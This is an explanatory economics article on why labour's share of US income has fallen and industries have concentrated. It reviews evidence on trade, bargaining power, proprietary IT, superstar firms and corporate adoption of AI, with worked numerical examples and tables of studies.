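The main reply is that payroll has also fallen as a percentage of sales. In the example, payroll is 60% of sales however statisticians treat the software, so the accounting change cannot lower that ratio. In US manufacturing, the ratio fell by almost seven percentage points between 1982 and 2012, according to the data Autor and colleagues used. Payroll also fell by 16 points as a share of the census measure of value added, which does not count software that factories write for themselves.

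This reply rules out the accounting explanation for manufacturing but not for the rest of the economy, because payroll as a share of sales barely changed in retail, wholesale and services. Outsourcing also lowers this ratio, for instance when a firm dismisses its programmers and rents equivalent software.

The effects of these adjustments cannot be added together. Adding a third, another third, 60% and the whole decline would give more than twice the actual fall. The studies cover different sectors and periods, and some adjust for the same income. For example, a founder's profit can be both disguised pay and a return on software.

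Barr thinks changes in how statisticians assign income explain part of the decline, but a downward trend remains after adjustment. In a Boston Fed brief, *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline*, Garga and Olivei (2026) also find that the fall since the pandemic appears across different measures and definitions. Both judgments fit the manufacturing evidence, but the size of the remaining decline in other sectors is much less certain.

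### What else could have caused the fall

Labour's share of income can fall while pay rises. Marginal Revolution's *The Labor Share Fell. So What?* (2026) argues that a transfer from workers to owners is only one possible interpretation of the fall. If output grows from 100 to 120 and pay grows from 60 to 66, labour's share falls from 60% to 55% even though workers earn 10% more.

Barr named three research-supported explanations for the fall in labour's share: technology that reduces demand for workers, industries dominated by fewer companies, and workers' weaker bargaining power. Trade is another explanation, and technology can lower labour's share through cheaper equipment or automation. Each of these causes should affect the data differently.

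| Cause | Where labour's share should fall | What else should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper equipment | At most firms, since all of them can buy it | Spending on equipment rises faster than pay |
| Automation | At firms that install the machines | Those firms need fewer workers for the same output |
| Trade | In industries that compete with imports or move work abroad | Little changes in restaurants, shops and other local services |
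| Weaker bargaining power | At firms that used to pay more than the going wage | Pay at those firms falls towards the going wage, without a gain in productivity |
| Reallocation to superstars | In the industry as a whole, but not at the typical firm | Sales move to firms with high markups |

**Cheaper equipment.** *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis and Neiman, 2014) attributed about half of the worldwide fall to cheaper investment goods, especially computers. Cheaper equipment lowers labour's share only if firms buy so much more of it that their spending on equipment grows faster than their wage bill. Suppose a firm spends 60 on workers and 40 on equipment, and equipment becomes 25% cheaper. If the firm keeps the same amount of equipment, it now spends 30 on it, and labour's share of costs rises from 60% to 67%. *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021)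 estimated that US manufacturers do not increase their equipment purchases enough to lower labour's share. The typical manufacturing plant's labour share also rose between 1967 and 2012, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation because the lower prices were available to every plant.

Returns on capital are another clue. Phillips quotes JPMorgan's Michael Feroli, who found that they have been unusually high in the nonfinancial corporate sector since the pandemic. If firms had simply bought more machines because machines were cheap, each dollar of capital should not be earning more than before. Higher profit margins would better explain the high returns, although unrecorded software and research could also make returns look higher than they are.

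Low interest rates and a low labour share may have a common cause, which complicates the comparison. *The R\*–Labor Share Nexus* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) presents a model in which structural changes that move the natural rate of interest, the rate consistent with a stable economy, also move labour's share.

**Automation** is the hardest explanation to separate from reallocation, because large firms are often the first to automate. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) found that French manufacturers that bought robots took business from competitors while their own labour shares fell. Industry totals look much the same under either explanation, so to tell the two apart, researchers need to know what each firm bought and when its labour share started to fall.

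**Trade.** Elsby and colleagues found that growth in imports could account for 3.3 of the 3.9 percentage points that payroll's share of US income lost over about 25 years. They suspected that companies had moved the most labour-intensive work abroad. However, Autor and colleagues found that labour's share fell no more in the manufacturing industries most exposed to Chinese imports than in other manufacturing industries. The decline since 2019 is also too widespread for trade to be the main cause, because Garga and Olivei found it in a broad range of industries.

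**Workers may have lost bargaining power.** Unions have lost members, and shareholders may have gained influence over pay. Falato, Kim and von Wachter estimate in *Shareholder Power and the Decline of Labor* that the growth of large institutional shareholders could explain about a quarter of the long-run fall. Workers lost more where unions were weak and where few local employers competed for them. Shareholders' returns rose but workers' productivity did not, which fits a transfer of income from workers to shareholders better than the rise of more efficient firms. In manufacturing, though, Kehrig and Vincent found that plants with very low labour shares paid about the same wages as comparable plants, so low pay does not explain those plants' low labour shares.

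The New York Fed economists also tested whether payroll's share fell because the economy had moved from sectors with high labour shares, such as health care, to sectors with low ones. They divided the economy into 14 sectors and found that in each of three periods (1999–2004, 2007–2012 and 2019–2024), the fall came almost entirely from changes within sectors. This does not count against the superstar hypothesis, because a shift of customers from small shops to a large chain happens within retail, and a comparison of sectors would not show it.

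### How much AI can explain

AI cannot have started a decline that began around 2001. Popular Information puts labour's share at 63.9% in the first quarter of 2000. The figure BLS published in September 2026 was 52.8%, which is 11.1 percentage points lower, and 8.6 of those points were lost before 2025. Machine learning spread among firms in the 2010s, when labour's share was fairly steady. Generative AI could have affected labour's share only in the last few years.

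Economists disagree about AI's role in those years. Scheid (2026), writing for S&P Global, attributes the record low at least in part to the adoption of AI. Phillips reports that some researchers think AI is already holding down pay while raising profits and share prices. According to Reuters, Barr saw signs that AI was replacing workers in some sectors, especially younger and less experienced ones, but found relatively little displacement so far and some evidence of added jobs.

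On the other side, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge in a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, that AI had only small effects on employment and productivity up to mid-2026. They add that most firms were using AI little or not at all, and that the recent improvement in productivity probably came from changes that predated generative AI. Gregory Daco of EY-Parthenon agrees, and in an interview with Roytburg he credited a decade of ordinary automation, cost-cutting and investment. But he expects the gains from AI to go first to a few large firms, and he sees no reason why labour's share should stop falling at 50%.

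The New York Fed economists see little new in the recent decline. Before 2000, labour's share usually rose in a recession, fell during the recovery and rose again late in the expansion. It has followed a similar path so far since the pandemic, which suggests that some of the fall could reverse without any change in technology. Jared Bernstein is less hopeful in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, because the share has been falling despite low unemployment, which in the past gave workers the bargaining power to win a larger share.

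The arithmetic of the 2026 record low also gives AI only a limited role. Labour's share can be written as:

labour share = hourly pay ÷ (output per hour × price of output)

If AI let workers produce more without a matching rise in pay, output per hour should have grown unusually fast. In the September data for all US businesses, including farms, output per hour rose 2.1% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, close to its average growth since 1947. Hourly pay rose 3.5% and the price of output rose 4.7% over the same period. Together, the three changes lowered labour's share by about 3.2%. Even if output per hour had not grown, labour's share would have fallen by 1.1%, because pay rose less than prices. Roytburg reports that oil drove much of the inflation that spring and summer.

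AI may have contributed to the fall by raising prices. Carollo and colleagues found that building data centres had pushed up the prices of inputs such as memory chips. When an American chip company earns more on each chip and its payroll does not grow, labour's share falls even if no customer has replaced a worker with AI. The effect is smaller than the spending on data centres suggests, because the United States imports much of the equipment, so the income from making it goes to workers and owners abroad.

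Garga and Olivei come closest to directly testing what caused the recent decline. They compared industries and found that technological change explains part of the fall since the pandemic, while the evidence for a separate rise in market power is more limited. They add that technology may itself have increased market power. Their result is evidence about technology in general, including older software and machinery as well as AI.

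## How to tell whether digital technology is the cause

Large firms use more information technology (IT) than small ones, but a firm that grows for some other reason can also afford a bigger IT department. The claim that technology made firms large therefore needs a mechanism with testable predictions, and evidence that IT investment came before growth or did not depend on it. The leading alternative explanation is that competition weakened while firms were installing computers.

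### Why digital technology may favour large firms

Software usually has a high fixed cost and almost no cost per extra unit. Suppose a stock-control system costs $10 million a year, however much the firm sells, and lowers the cost of each unit from $10 to $9.

| | Large firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold per year | 20 million | 2 million |
| Saving on unit costs | $20 million | $2 million |
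| Cost of the software | $10 million | $10 million |
| Net gain | +$10 million | −$8 million |

The system pays for itself only at firms that sell more than 10 million units. If the large firm charged $12 before, it can now charge $11.60 and take customers from the small firm. Its markup still rises, from 1.2 to 1.29, because its marginal cost has fallen by more than its price.

This advantage depends on the software being proprietary, built by a firm for its own use. If a supplier rented out the same system for 40 cents a unit, the small firm would save 60 cents on every unit and could match the price cut. Jin and McElheran (2018) argue that rented cloud services are most valuable to young plants, which don't yet know how much computing they will need and can adjust their spending quickly. Established plants gain more from systems they own and customise.

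Network effects and data are a second possible mechanism. Sellers prefer the online marketplace with the most buyers, and buyers prefer the one with the most sellers. Data can work in a similar way because each order improves a shop's forecasts and recommendations, which attract more customers, who produce more data. Both effects are weaker if customers use several services, and the data effect is also weaker if extra data adds little to what the firm already knows.

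Data can also raise profits without making the product better. In a model calibrated to US firms, Asriyan and Kohlhas (2026) estimate that advances in data processing raised productivity by 3.8–4.4% over two decades, because firms made better choices about what to produce and how much. Welfare rose by only 0.3–1.4%, partly because firms also used the information to charge customers different prices based on what they would pay.

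IT can also let a firm copy its methods across many sites, as CVS did with its pharmacies. Suppose a chain has three shops of equal size, where handling an order costs $8, $10 and $12. If the chain uses software to spread the $8 shop's routine to the other two, its average cost falls from $10 to $8. A competitor with only one shop can't cut its costs this way. If this mechanism matters, firms that invest more in IT should open more sites, and their sales should grow faster than their workforce.

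Digital technology can also favour smaller firms, because cheap communication makes it easier to buy from other firms instead of doing everything in-house. *Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?*, published in 1994, examined the shift of US economic activity towards smaller firms after 1975 and found evidence that IT investment had contributed to it. The effect of computers on firm size can therefore differ between periods.

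### Whether firms that invest in IT grow faster

Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang (2023), in *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration*, used census data on US firms from 2004 to 2013 to test the copying mechanism. They measured IT intensity as IT spending per worker. They report that each additional $60 per worker was associated with two more employees and $1 million more in revenue. Firms with 1% higher IT intensity had about 0.03% more sites and operated in more places and industries. The gain in revenue was larger for big firms and statistically significant only for them.

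The revenue figure is too large to be the effect of IT spending alone. At a firm with 1,000 workers, $60 per worker is $60,000 a year. Firms that spend more on IT may also have better managers or be preparing to expand for other reasons.

To deal with this problem, the researchers used an instrument, which is a variable that affects how much IT a firm buys but should not affect its size in any other way. They chose the share of an industry's workers who do their jobs sitting down, since those workers are more likely to use computers. They still found that IT increased firm size, especially as measured by revenue. But industries with many desk workers, such as finance, differ from construction or restaurants in regulation and exposure to trade. If those differences affect firm size, the instrument does not isolate the effect of IT.

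The study also found that a 1% increase in IT spending per worker went with a 0.1% fall in labour's share, measured as payroll divided by sales. At that rate, if a firm doubled this spending, its payroll would fall from 20% of sales to about 18.7%. The fall was clear among larger firms but not among the smallest. Outsourcing could account for some of it.

In a revised version of the study, which covers about 5,000 firms, Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues (2023) describe the effects on employment as smaller and more ambiguous than those on sales. This fits Kehrig and Vincent's "shooting stars" better than it fits superstars with constant labour shares.

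In *Digital Capital and Superstar Firms*, Tambe, Hitt and colleagues (2020) studied digital capital, which they define as the assets that make IT useful but do not appear in company accounts, such as staff training and redesigned ways of working. They used LinkedIn profiles to count each firm's IT workers and compared the counts with the firm's market value between 1987 and 2016. When a firm spent an extra dollar on IT workers, its market value was typically about nine dollars higher. The researchers attribute much of this difference to digital capital.

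Market value can rise because a firm has more digital capital or because investors pay more for what it already has. Tambe and colleagues separated the two by estimating what it costs firms to build this capital quickly. The price of digital capital surged during the dot-com boom and then collapsed, but the quantity grew over most of the period. By 2016 it equaled about a quarter of the firms' physical capital. Most of the growth was in the tenth of firms with the highest market value. These results come from firms that existed throughout the period, so they exclude Google, Facebook and Amazon. When newer firms were included, the gap between the top tenth and the rest was wider.

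There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, the method assumes competitive markets. If investors value a firm for its market power, and firms with market power also employ many IT workers, the method counts expected monopoly profits as digital capital. Digital capital did predict productivity about three years later, which suggests that at least some of it was real. But the researchers measured output in dollars, so a firm could also appear more productive because it raised its prices. Second, most of the increase in concentration came from one broad group of industries, including information, finance and professional services. Manufacturing, trade and construction showed no significant change.

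### Whether industries that invest in IT become more concentrated

One firm's gain can be another's loss, so evidence about individual firms does not show what happens to an industry. Bessen (2020), in *Industry Concentration and Information Technology*, compared whole US industries instead. Bessen measured proprietary IT mainly by the share of workers who develop software and computer systems, and left out industries that sell software. Industries that relied more on proprietary IT became more concentrated, and their four largest firms gained most. Bessen estimated that proprietary IT accounted for most of the rise in concentration, and that investment in proprietary software was $250 billion a year.

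Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang used an instrument that Bessen had devised, the share of sedentary workers. Any flaw in it would affect both studies, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. In slides on the later study, Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues (2025) also report that industries that adopted IT faster between 2004 and 2013 became more concentrated in both sales and employment.

*Intangibles and industry concentration* (Bajgar, Criscuolo and Timmis, 2025) links concentration to investment in intangible capital, using data from 2002 to 2017 for 11 European countries, Japan and the United States. The link was strongest for innovation and for software and data, and stronger in more globalised industries. The article's main estimate, as quoted in *Market concentration and intangibles* (2026), is that an increase of one standard deviation in intangible investment as a share of value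 added was associated with a rise in concentration of 1.5 percentage points over the next four years, about a third of the average rise.

Their instruments are more varied than Bessen's. One is investment in intangibles in other countries, which should not depend on whether a particular domestic firm is growing, though a worldwide change in an industry could still raise both investment and concentration everywhere. Another is tax incentives for research. Governments set these, but they affect research more directly than software. The results held with both instruments and were similar across the United States, Japan and Europe.

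The longer-run evidence is weaker than it first appears. In a 2022 draft of their study of a century of US concentration, Kwon and colleagues reported that concentration rose most in the industries and decades where research and IT took up a growing share of investment. They also found that concentration rose faster where there were more breakthrough patents, which helped answer the objection that large firms might simply report their research and IT spending more fully. They concluded that technology had strengthened economies of scale.

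Kwon and colleagues do not present this link as a finding in the 2024 article. They limit their conclusions to the long rise in concentration and mention technology as one of several explanations in other researchers' work. The result may still be right, but only the draft supports it. The draft also combined research with IT, so its results for the early twentieth century are not evidence about computers.

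Robots may have a similar effect to software. In *Automation and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, Firooz, Liu and Wang (2025) found that greater use of robots contributed to the rise of US superstar firms in the 2000s and 2010s. In their model, a firm must pay a fixed cost each year to use robots, so automation mainly benefits large, productive firms. Because robots replace workers, sales become more concentrated than employment, as they have in US manufacturing. Robots can therefore lower labour's share both by replacing workers within a firm and by helping that firm grow.

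### How much cheaper IT could explain

*Information Technology and Returns to Scale* (Lashkari, Bauer and Boussard, 2024) uses unusually detailed data on what individual French firms spend on hardware and software to estimate how falling IT prices changed the country's industries. In these data, larger firms use more IT relative to their workforce and other equipment. Suppose IT makes up 10% of a large firm's costs and 2% of a small firm's. If the price of IT halves and neither firm buys more, the large firm's costs fall by 5% and the small firm's by 1%.

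The study's explanation is that large firms are harder to coordinate and IT helps them with this. Evidence from Belgium only partly supports it. *The Return on Information Technology* (2019), a column reposted on Naked Capitalism, reports that 1% more IT capital raised value added by 0.17% at firms with more than 250 employees and by 0.08% at firms with fewer than five. Yet large Belgian firms did not spend a larger share of their revenue on IT. The choice of measure may explain part of the difference between this result and the study's, because a large firm that sells more per worker can have more IT per worker without spending a larger share of its revenue on it.

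In their 2019 working paper, Lashkari, Bauer and Boussard use firms' IT investment from 1995 to 2007 to build a model, then estimate what the fall in IT prices from 1990 to 2007 would have done on its own. In the model, concentration rises by about half as much as it did in France. In the abstract of the published version, they write that falling prices can explain "much of" the change. The estimate assumes that no other causes changed the economy, so it shows what cheaper IT could have done, not what would have happened without it.

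The French results also show that sales can become more concentrated without a fall in the overall labour share. Sales moved towards firms with low labour shares, which on its own would have lowered the overall share by about four percentage points between 1990 and 2007, but labour's share rose enough within firms to offset this. The model produces the same pattern at half the size, with about two points lost through reallocation and two gained within firms. Labour's share rises within firms because, when IT gets cheaper, firms don't increase their purchases enough to offset the lower price, as with equipment at US manufacturers.

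In this model, large firms can have lower labour shares even if all firms charge the same markup. Coordination becomes harder as a firm grows, so an extra unit costs more than the average unit. A price based on the cost of the extra unit therefore leaves a larger profit. A low labour share alone does not show that a large firm's markup is unusually high.

### Why the same technology could raise growth and then slow it

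In two models, technology alone explains both the faster US productivity growth of the late 1990s and the slow growth since the mid-2000s. The slow growth is therefore weaker evidence against technology as the cause of concentration than it seems.

In *A Theory of Falling Growth and Rising Rents*, Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2023) assume that some firms are permanently more efficient than others. The cost of managing many product lines at first stops the efficient firms from taking over every market. When IT lowers that cost, efficient firms expand and replace less efficient ones, so productivity grows faster. Sales become more concentrated, and labour's overall share falls because the expanding firms have high markups.

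After the expansion, efficient firms compete with each other in more markets, which makes innovation less profitable. Suppose an efficient firm can make a product for $8 and an ordinary one for $10. If the efficient firm improves the product so that customers will pay 5% more for it, it can charge almost $10.50 against an ordinary competitor and earn about $2.50 a unit. Against another efficient firm, it can charge only about $8.40 and earn 40 cents. Firms innovate less, and growth slows. In the model, markups also fall within individual firms even as the average across all firms rises.

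De Ridder (2024) reaches a similar result through a different mechanism in *Market Power and Innovation in the Intangible Economy*. In the model, software raises fixed costs but lowers marginal costs, and the firms that use it best can undercut newcomers, even those with better products. At first, these firms' lower costs raise productivity. Later, fewer firms enter and innovate because they expect to be undercut. De Ridder estimated the model with French and US data and found that it could reproduce the rise and later slowdown in productivity growth since the mid-1990s.

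Slow productivity growth therefore does not rule out technology as the cause of concentration. Markups at existing firms could help distinguish the two models, because software raises them in De Ridder's model, while competition between efficient firms lowers them in the other. This test is inconclusive for now because researchers disagree about whether those markups rose or fell in the United States.

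### The case for weak competition

Gutiérrez and Philippon argue that much of US concentration comes from weak antitrust enforcement and barriers that keep new firms out. They say authorities allowed too many mergers, and established firms lobbied for regulations that were harder for small competitors to meet. This explanation does not require large firms to be more efficient.

Europe is an important comparison because its firms can buy the same computers and software as US firms. In *How EU Markets Became More Competitive than US Markets* (2018), Gutiérrez and Philippon found that European markets were less competitive than US markets until the 1990s but now have lower concentration, excess profits and barriers to entry. They credit the EU's competition authorities, which are more independent from politicians than their US counterparts. Gutiérrez and Piton found that labour shares were stable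 outside the United States, which also counts against a purely technological cause.

Other research finds that concentration rose in Europe too. Both findings can be true, since concentration can be lower in Europe than in the United States and still be rising. Bajgar, Berlingieri and colleagues (2019) argue in their OECD slides, *Industry Concentration in Europe and North America*, that such a broad increase is less likely to come from one country's policies, though they caution that their evidence is descriptive. France's stable labour share does not rule out technology as the cause either, because it hid a shift towards firms with low labour shares.

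Gutiérrez and Philippon's test of entry is harder to reconcile with a purely technological explanation. New firms should enter an industry when investors value its existing firms at much more than their assets cost, because the gap suggests that entry would be profitable. In *The Failure of Free Entry* (2019), they found that US firms responded this way until the late 1990s but then stopped. Regulation and lobbying could explain the change, but higher returns to scale could not. One weakness of the test is that unrecorded digital capital also raises market value relative to recorded assets. A new firm would have to build that capital too, so the opportunity may be smaller than it looks.

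The evidence on whether concentration comes with faster productivity growth depends on the period studied. In *From Good to Bad Concentration?*, Covarrubias, Gutiérrez and Philippon (2020) attribute US concentration in the 1990s to tougher price competition, investment in intangibles and more productive leaders. They found that after 2000, concentration came with less investment, slower productivity growth and higher prices. In *Growing Oligopolies, Prices, Output, and Productivity*, Ganapati (2021) used US census data from 1972 to 2012 and found faster growth in productivity and output in industries that became more concentrated, with no clear difference in prices. An average over forty years could hide a later change, so this result does not refute the 2020 paper's findings for the years after 2000.

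ITIF (2021) cites an OECD estimate that, across countries, a ten-point rise in concentration corresponded to prices 2.3% lower. The OECD paper, *Intangibles and industry concentration*, covers 2002 to 2014 and also reports rising markups and less turnover among the top firms. Prices can fall while markups rise, as the stock-control example shows. Lower prices are evidence that costs fell, but they do not show whether firms would have passed more of the saving to customers under stronger competition.

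Direct tests of antitrust enforcement give less support to the weak-competition account. In their 2022 draft, Kwon and colleagues found no significant link between overall concentration and either the number of antitrust cases the Justice Department filed or its antitrust budget. These measures are crude because a few important cases can deter many mergers. The published article does not assess competition policy. Kwon and colleagues also noted that antitrust could matter more in the market for a particular product than in the whole economy. Miller's review of individual industries is more relevant to that possibility, and it also offers little support for weak enforcement as an explanation.

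The evidence that technology is one cause of concentration is stronger than the evidence for barriers to entry, because the link appears in many countries and in studies that use different measures. Estimates of technology's contribution range from about a third to most of the rise, so barriers to entry may also explain part of it, especially in the United States after 2000. The two causes can also reinforce each other, as when a firm wins its market with better software and then buys the competitors that could have challenged it.

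### Which technologies and years the evidence covers

None of these studies estimates a separate effect of AI. Some of the later data may include machine learning, for example through the IT workers that Tambe and colleagues counted or the software and data in the cross-country study. No study in the table measures generative AI.

| Study | Technology | Place | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bessen | Proprietary IT | United States | About 1997–2012 |
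| Tambe and colleagues | IT workers and digital capital | United States | 1987–2016 |
| Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang | IT spending per worker | United States | 2004–2013 |
| Jin and McElheran | Owned and rented IT | US manufacturing | 2006–2014 |
| Lashkari and colleagues | Hardware and software | France | 1990–2007; firms' IT data from 1995 |
| Bajgar and colleagues | Research, software, data and other intangibles | 13 countries | 2002–2017 |
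| Kwon and colleagues, 2022 draft | Research and IT | United States | Long-run data to 2018 |
| Firooz, Liu and Wang | Robots | United States | 2000s and 2010s |
| Aghion and colleagues | IT, represented by lower costs of managing many products | United States | 1990s onwards |
| De Ridder | Software and other intangibles | France and United States | Mid-1990s onwards |
| Asriyan and Kohlhas | Data processing | United States | About the past two decades |

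## How to tell whether firms that use AI gain more than others

No systematic data exist on what firms spend on AI, so researchers use indirect measures, such as the skills of a firm's staff or the wording of its annual report. They identify a different group of firms as AI users with each measure. Babina's 2026 review of these measures also distinguishes what firms do with AI from what investors believe they do with it.

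| Measure | What it captures | What it misses or distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Résumés of staff | Firms that build AI or adapt it themselves | Firms that rent finished tools |
| Job advertisements | Plans to hire AI staff | Vacancies that stay empty; staff who arrive when a firm buys another |
| Patents | Invention of AI | Use of AI that others invented |
| Surveys | Any use, including rented tools | How much firms use AI; answers depend on the question |
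| An AI seller's usage records | How much customers use its product | Use of competitors' products |
| Company reports | What managers tell investors | Firms that use AI without mentioning it |
| Share prices | What investors expect | Whether the expected gains arrive |

Some measures exaggerate the lead of large firms in AI adoption. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, counts a firm as an AI adopter if at least one of its job advertisements mentions AI, so a firm that posts more advertisements has more chances to qualify. By November 2025, 5.7% of US firms counted as adopters. Among the 1% of firms with the most advertisements, an average of 49.9% did in 2025. If every advertisement had a 1% chance of mentioning AI, a firm with 10 advertisements would have about a 10% chance of counting as an adopter, and a firm with 500 would have a 99% chance.

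Survey results depend heavily on how the question is worded. Until October 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services", a phrase that the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* calls narrower than it might appear. A shop owner who used AI only to write marketing emails could reasonably have answered no. In November the Bureau began asking about use in any business function. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) reports that 10% of firms said yes in the last survey with the old question, up four percentage points in a year. Within three months, 18% said yes to the new question, and most of that increase probably came from the change in wording.

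### Firms that hired AI staff between 2010 and 2018

The most detailed evidence on firms that use AI covers the years before generative AI. In *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024) measured a firm's investment in AI by the share of its US employees who worked on AI.

To identify those employees, they used 180 million US job advertisements to learn which skills go with AI. For each of about 15,000 skills, they calculated the share of advertisements asking for it that also mentioned AI or one of its main branches, such as machine learning. The share was 90% for TensorFlow, a programming tool for machine learning, and 0.3% for Microsoft Office. They then searched a database of résumés, covering about 64% of the US workforce, for the 67 skills most closely tied to AI. They counted someone as an AI worker in a given year if one of these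 terms appeared in that person's job title, job description, or recent patents, publications or awards.

AI workers were rare. Their share of employees at listed US firms rose from 0.04% in 2007 to 0.29% in 2018.

The main test, called a long difference, compares the change in each firm's share of AI workers from 2010 to 2018 with the change in its sales, employment and market value over the same years. Because the test compares only changes, a lasting difference between two firms, such as a better location, can't produce the result unless it also affects how fast they grow. The researchers compared firms within the same broad sector and adjusted for their size, age and cash in 2010 and for the local workforce. They excluded the technology sector to concentrate on firms that use AI, leaving 1,052 listed firms.

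If a firm's share of AI workers rose by one standard deviation more than another's, its sales typically grew 19.5% more over the eight years. The table shows the results for all firms and for three groups of firms, divided by number of employees in 2010.

| Firms | Sales | Employment | Market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +19.5% | +18.1% | +22.3% |
| Smallest third | −0.1% | −2.1% | +0.8% |
| Middle third | +18.3% | +15.7% | +17.0% |
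| Largest third | +20.4% | +18.2% | +24.2% |

The results for the smallest third of firms are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Babina and colleagues suggest that large firms gain more because they have more data for AI to learn from. But the middle third gained almost as much in sales as the largest, and the results hardly changed when the researchers dropped the largest 5% of firms, so the advantage wasn't confined to a few giants.

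One standard deviation is a bigger difference than it sounds, because the median listed firm did not increase its share of AI workers at all. The result can also be stated as a comparison between groups: sales grew by 31% more at the quarter of firms that invested most in AI than at the rest.

These firms grew without earning visibly more on each sale. Their operating expenses rose by 19.1%, almost exactly as much as their sales, and their markups did not visibly change. Nor did sales per worker or total factor productivity. The growth seems to have come from new products, since firms that invested more in AI registered about 13% more trademarks and 24% more patents on products, but no more patents on production processes.

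This supports the claim that AI helps firms win sales, but not the profit claim. It also limits how AI could have affected labour's share. If sales and employment grow at the same rate and pay per worker keeps pace with sales per worker, payroll stays the same percentage of sales. The growth of these firms could then have lowered labour's overall share only if their own labour shares were already below average.

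### Whether AI caused the growth

As with IT, the growth may have come first and paid for the specialists. To check, the researchers followed firms year by year. Firms that invested more in AI had not been growing faster in the two years before they invested, and their sales pulled ahead two to three years afterwards. The link also remained after the researchers adjusted for investment in robots, other IT and ordinary data analysis.

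Those checks can't rule out that firms hire AI staff ahead of growth they already plan. A company that expects to launch a new range of products in three years may hire AI staff now, and the products might have sold well without those hires. The researchers therefore used an instrument, as the IT studies did, and chose firms' old ties to universities.

Some universities had many AI researchers before 2010, when few companies outside the technology sector wanted AI graduates. Demand rose sharply from around 2012, and by 2018 the share of new graduates going into AI jobs had roughly tripled at these universities, to about 1.5%, while staying below 0.5% elsewhere. Firms tend to keep recruiting from the same places, and the average firm hires 44% of its new graduates from five universities. A firm that had many science and engineering staff from, say, Carnegie Mellon in 2010 was therefore well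 placed to hire AI specialists a few years later, even though it had built those ties for other reasons.

The instrument for each firm is the share of its science and engineering staff in 2010 who had graduated from a university strong in AI. With the full set of adjustments, Babina and colleagues estimated that an extra standard deviation of AI investment raised sales by 32%, employment by 33% and market value by 36%. These estimates are larger than those from the simple comparison, but the difference is within the margin of error.

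The instrument fails if ties to these universities helped firms grow in some other way. The researchers adjusted for ties to universities that were strong in computer science generally or ranked in the national top ten. They also found that the firms with the strongest ties had not been growing faster before 2010 and had not been increasing their recruitment from these universities. This makes it less likely that those firms were already better or had anticipated the AI boom.

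Bias from location is harder to remove. Firms hire 38% of their new graduates from universities in their home state, so firms with ties to Stanford are often in California, where business may have boomed for other reasons. Comparing only firms in the same state reduced the estimated effect on sales from 47% to 32%, and on employment from 58% to 33%. Location had evidently inflated the earlier estimates, and it could still inflate the final ones because business conditions can differ within a state, for example between San Francisco and Fresno. Graduates' other skills could also bias the estimates. If graduates of these universities were also unusually good at building apps or online shops, and those skills became more valuable after 2010, the instrument would capture the effect of those skills as well as that of AI. The absence of faster growth before 2010 can't rule this out.

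*Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms* (2026) raises a problem with interpreting this study that even a perfect instrument would not solve. A firm may grow because customers leave its competitors. Suppose two firms each sell $100 million. One invests in AI and grows to $110 million, and the other loses those customers and shrinks to $90 million. The gap between them is $20 million, but the AI user gained only $10 million and total sales did not change. Taking customers from competitors counts as a gain for a claim about shares of revenue, but the 19.5% is not an estimate of the growth that AI would bring if every firm adopted it.

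### Productivity and profit since 2018

Newer data have changed the productivity result. Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, updated the measure of AI staff to include generative AI and agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own). They found a link between AI investment and productivity growth in recent years but not in the decade before. Long (2026), in *Fact of the Week*, reports that from 2018 to 2024, firms whose share of AI workers grew by one standard deviation more had 6.2 percentage points more growth in sales per worker and 7.5 points more growth in total factor productivity, or roughly one point a year. Acquisitions, offshoring, the pandemic and earlier productivity trends did not explain the link.

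In a summary for the University of Maryland, Babina adds that the gains build up over several years and come from AI jobs that create organisation capital, which is lasting knowledge built into a firm's own systems and routines. An example would be a system that records how a company's best engineers diagnose faults. According to Long, 58% of AI jobs create this kind of capital, compared with 31% of other jobs.

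If the finding holds, it matters for labour's share, because payroll falls as a percentage of sales when sales per worker rise by an extra six points and pay doesn't rise as fast. That would differ from the period 2010 to 2018, when sales and employment grew together. But higher prices or outsourcing can also raise sales per worker, so the figure needs support from data on value added. The measure also still counts AI staff at listed firms, so it misses the growing number of firms that use AI without employing specialists.

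Yu and colleagues used company reports instead and got a different result on productivity. They extracted passages about AI from the annual reports of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large listed US firms, and had a language model score each company from 1 (no sign of use) to 5 (AI is central to its strategy and results). In 2025, 11% of companies scored 5 and another 10% scored 4. These companies had higher profit margins but no higher revenue per employee. Margins dipped at lower levels of adoption.

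The margins are weak evidence of what AI users gain. A company scores 4 or 5 only if its report links AI to its finances, so companies with good results to report are more likely to qualify. Two-thirds of the high-scoring companies are also in the technology sector, which includes companies that sell AI, and sellers' margins don't show whether their customers profit from it. Yu and colleagues describe their results only as correlations.

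### Who uses AI now

The best figures for the whole US economy come from the Census Bureau's survey of November 2025 to January 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function. That figure counts every firm equally, whatever its size. The firms that used AI employed 32% of workers, so larger firms were more likely to use it. In information, professional services and finance, 50–60% of very large firms used AI.

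The share of firms using AI grew slowly in later waves. Yu and colleagues put it at 19.8% in late April 2026. Among firms with 250 or more employees, they put it at 35.3% a month earlier.

Firm-level figures can miss use by employees. In the winter survey, workers used AI for their own tasks in 23% of firms, more than the 18% that had adopted it in a business function. Of the firms that had adopted AI, 57% used it in no more than three functions, most often in sales and marketing. Bonney and colleagues also found that firms using AI more broadly performed better, although successful firms may have more money and staff to try it.

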